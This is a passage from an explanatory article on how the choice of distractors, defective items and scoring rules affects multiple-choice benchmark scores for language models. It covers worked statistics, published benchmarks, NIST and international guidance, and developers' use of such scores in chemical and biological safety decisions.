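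Suppose experts check every item and find 24 defective ones, all in the hard setting. These account for at most 6 points of the gap (24/400), and only if the model answered all 24 correctly in the easy setting and lost the point for all 24 in the hard one. In that case, restoring the points would raise the hard score to 77% and reduce the gap to 19 points. If each defect is a second defensible answer, a perfect solver would lose only about half of the 24 points, so the likely effect is closer to 3 percentage points.

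A better check is to drop the 24 stems from both settings and recalculate everything. Suppose the model answered 8 of them correctly in both settings, 15 only in the easy setting and one in neither.

| | All stems | Without the 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both settings | 280 | 272 |
| Right only in the easy setting | 104 | 89 |
| Right only in the hard setting | 4 | 4 |
| Right in neither | 12 | 11 |
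| Easy score | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Hard score | 71.0% | 73.4% |
| Gap | 25.0 points | 22.6 points |
| 95% interval | 20.5 to 29.5 | 18.1 to 27.1 |

Removing defective items can also widen a gap. If the model had answered all 24 correctly in both settings, the gap on the remaining stems would have been 26.6 points.

The 6-point limit holds only because the experts checked all 400 hard items. If they had checked a random 100 and found 6 defective, the estimated rate would still be 6%, but its 95% interval would run from about 3% to 12.5%, so defects could explain as many as 12 or 13 points.

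The evaluator could report the result like this:

> With four options, the model answered 96% of 400 questions correctly when the wrong options were easy and 71% when they were hard, a difference of 25 points (95% interval 20.5 to 29.5). Experts found 24 defective questions in the hard version. Without those questions, the difference was 22.6 points (18.1 to 27.1).

These numbers support the claim that the hard distractors substantially lowered the model's accuracy on these questions and that defective items do not explain most of the fall.

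These results do not support the claim that the model knows the answers to only 71% of the questions. It may have guessed some of the 284 hard items correctly, and it might have answered some of the 104 stems where it changed from right to wrong correctly without seeing any options. A free-answer test would help settle this. The evaluator should also report the options-only accuracy and the expert scores beside the result.

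### Benchmarks that publish more than one score

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports single-try and consistent success side by side. The benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 families of four similar questions. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

If a model gets *c* of its six answers to a question right, the chance that four drawn at random are all right is C(c, 4) / C(6, 4). A model with five right answers out of six scores 83% on a single try but 5/15, or 33%, on this measure. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family estimates how often the model would get all 16 answers right, four to each question. The table gives the scores of five models with their 95% margins.

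| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | Four tries at all four questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% ± 1.5 | 97.5% ± 1.6 | 92.4% ± 4.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% ± 1.5 | 95.8% ± 1.9 | 86.9% ± 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% ± 2.2 | 91.5% ± 2.6 | 73.7% ± 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% ± 2.6 | 87.8% ± 3.0 | 63.0% ± 7.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% ± 4.4 | 52.6% ± 5.3 | 18.6% ± 6.0 |

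GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the strictest measure. Much of the increase comes from small error rates adding up over 16 answers. For the 12 best models, the strictest score was only 2 to 8 points higher than it would have been if failures on the four questions were independent. Publishing all the scores lets readers see this. If they saw only the strictest score, they might conclude that Claude Opus 5.5 fails more than a third of easy questions.

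Kelly and colleagues also report what they removed and why. They started with 315 complete families and dropped 64 because fewer than three of four people had solved the first question. An audit then removed 115 of the remaining 251 for ambiguity, wrong reference answers or similar faults. People answered 80.3% of the first questions correctly before any removals and 90.8% in the final set. The 90.8% is partly a result of selecting families by how many people had solved the first question.

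The researchers also chose questions that at least one model in a test panel had failed, so the scores do not estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general.

One published evaluation treats refusals as failures but also reports scores with refusals, answers cut off by the length limit and technical errors counted as correct. Only three pairs of adjacently ranked models swap places between the two versions. Evaluators can handle disputed items the same way, by reporting scores under both rules.

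Humanity's First Exam changes the scoring rule and the question's wording, but not the distractors. FeedBench, described in the *Leum-VL Technical Report* (2026), is a closer precedent. Its options are labels chosen by specialists in fields such as directing and screenwriting. Besides overall scores, it has a separate score for items whose distractors come from a list of labels easily confused with the key. Those items are a subset of the benchmark, so a lower score on them could partly reflect harder questions. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* avoids this problem by using the same 30 keys with both of its distractor pools.

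*OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to tests without answer options. In this benchmark, an AI system must work out which household device a person means. In the pointing task, easy scenes contain one possible device, medium scenes contain several, and hard scenes also include people who are not speaking. The benchmark has the same number of feasible computer-generated scenes at each level, so an evaluator can report the levels separately with similar precision.

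Researchers who publish several scores can also pick the most flattering one. Shepard guarded against this by deciding in advance to combine the results for all five text lengths, and by reporting both the multiple-choice and free-answer results even though they disagreed. Shepard also states that results from nearly identical distractors may extend to distractors of the same type, which proved about equally hard, but not to unrelated ones.

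### What official guidance covers

In January 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft guide to running automated benchmark tests of language models, and took comments on it until March 31. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists the draft's three parts: choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft and gives more detailed advice on item format and uncertainty. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators document the item format and grading method, and consider whether the format suits the intended use. It also recommends that they run each item several times and report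 results with standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals. It advises keeping full logs because summary figures such as mean accuracy are "insufficient on their own".

The network doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret its results, the two stages where distractors matter most. So an evaluator could follow all this advice and still publish a single score from one set of distractors.

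*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard, sets out a checklist for AI developers that publish chemical and biological safety tests. It covers the number and type of items, the scoring method, the uncertainty, the number of runs and the human baseline. It also includes results from "alternative testing conditions", where a developer could report both the easy and the hard setting. Another entry covers which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out.

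*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with this checklist. None of the reports gave an example question or stated concretely what result would have disproved its conclusions. The reports predate the checklist, so the developers could not have followed it.

### Multiple-choice scores in safety decisions

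Reed and colleagues describe a case in which the test format hid an improvement in a potentially dangerous skill. The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version with one right option per question, and its models o1 and o3 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, in which a model must identify every correct option, and o1 scored 35% while o3 scored 44%.

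OpenAI had used an early form of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference. But anyone who saw only the tie at 59% would have concluded that o3 was no better at this task than its predecessor. Human scores also need to come from the same setting as the model's. Reed and colleagues added an expert baseline to Google's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the only baseline available for this test came from the harder version, while the model had taken the easier one. They note that this comparison favours the model.

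Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) treats lower multiple-choice scores as an indirect sign that a model is less able to help someone cause harm, and the knowledge tested as "necessary, but not sufficient" for giving such help. Google shuffled the options and asked each question several times. Gemini 3 Pro improved significantly on a set of biology tests, but not on the virology test. Google also drew on open questions, expert attempts to extract harmful help, outside testers and early results from a laboratory trial in concluding that the model had not reached the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

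How well a low score indicates low risk depends on the distractors. Distractors closer to the correct answer lower the score without making the model any less knowledgeable, so a developer that switched to them could make a new model look safer than the last one. With easy distractors, once scores approach 100%, a more capable successor cannot score noticeably higher, and the developer may miss the increase in capability.

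Amazon used multiple-choice scores in a similar way to assess its Nova Premier model. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) judged the model safe for public release. Three of their four automated tests of chemical and biological knowledge were multiple-choice. The last column below gives the standard error of the difference between Nova Premier's score and that of the earlier Nova Pro, calculated from the scores as if they were independent.

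| Test | Questions | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 1,273 | 82% | 84% | 1.5 points |
| WMDP, chemistry | 408 | 63% | 66% | 3.3 points |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 34% | 48% | 6.6 points |

Krishna and colleagues call the gains on the two WMDP tests modest but reliable. The scores alone do not show that the gains are reliable, since both are smaller than two standard errors. A paired comparison using the results for each question might show that they are.

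The release decision rested on these scores and on outside experts' ratings of the model's replies to 120 prompts. Its direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but 6.6 for completeness, and the experts concluded that the model was not capable enough to cross Amazon's threshold for biological threats. Rewriting the distractors would not change this expert evidence, but it could change the model's 84% on WMDP biology. With much easier distractors, that score could rise into the high nineties and look alarming, and with distractors closer to the correct answer, it could fall far enough to look reassuring.

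A fixed threshold makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer's policy requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 80% or more on a test of dangerous knowledge. The model in the worked example would need them if it were tested with easy distractors, where it scores 96%, but not with hard ones, where it scores 71%. The policy therefore has to specify the distractors as well as the score, and the developer should fix both before testing the model.

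Refusals can also lower a score on dangerous topics. If a refusal counts as a wrong answer, a model may appear ignorant because its safeguards are working, and someone who gets around them will find it more capable than its score indicated. Some evaluators reverse the scoring. In Ai2's data, refusing or failing to supply the dangerous knowledge in WMDP counted as success, so models with stronger general reasoning tended to score lower. A report should state whether a higher or lower score is better and whether the safeguards were on.

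### Which error costs more

The score that deserves most weight depends on the decision and on which mistake would do more harm.

| Decision | Costly error | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on a model to choose between similar diagnoses | Trusting a model that cannot tell them apart | The hard score, beside experts' scores on the same items |
| Rejecting a small model for a simple sorting task | Paying for a larger model without need | The easy score, if the real categories are very different |
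| Retiring a benchmark | Discarding stems that could still separate the best models | The hard scores of several leading models, after checks for defects |
| Releasing a model that may have dangerous knowledge | Missing a capability that it has | The higher score with safeguards off, followed by open tasks and expert testing |

A cautious evaluator assumes that a model used for diagnosis is less competent than its best score suggests, but that a model in a safety assessment is more competent. The international network advises using worst-case statistics for risk assessment, which means using the highest score in a test of dangerous knowledge.

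A simple rule shows how strongly the costs can affect the decision. Let *F* be the cost of adding safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, *M* the cost of missing a real danger, and *p* the probability that the danger is real. If safeguards would prevent the harm, adding them has the lower expected cost when

p > F / (F + M)

If missing the danger would be 50 times as bad as adding an unnecessary safeguard, the developer should add safeguards whenever *p* exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. A score of 71% in the hard setting would be very unlikely to bring *p* that low, because the model still answered most of the questions correctly and may know some of the answers it missed. A score near chance in the easy setting would be more reassuring, if the model was trying to answer and the safeguards were off.
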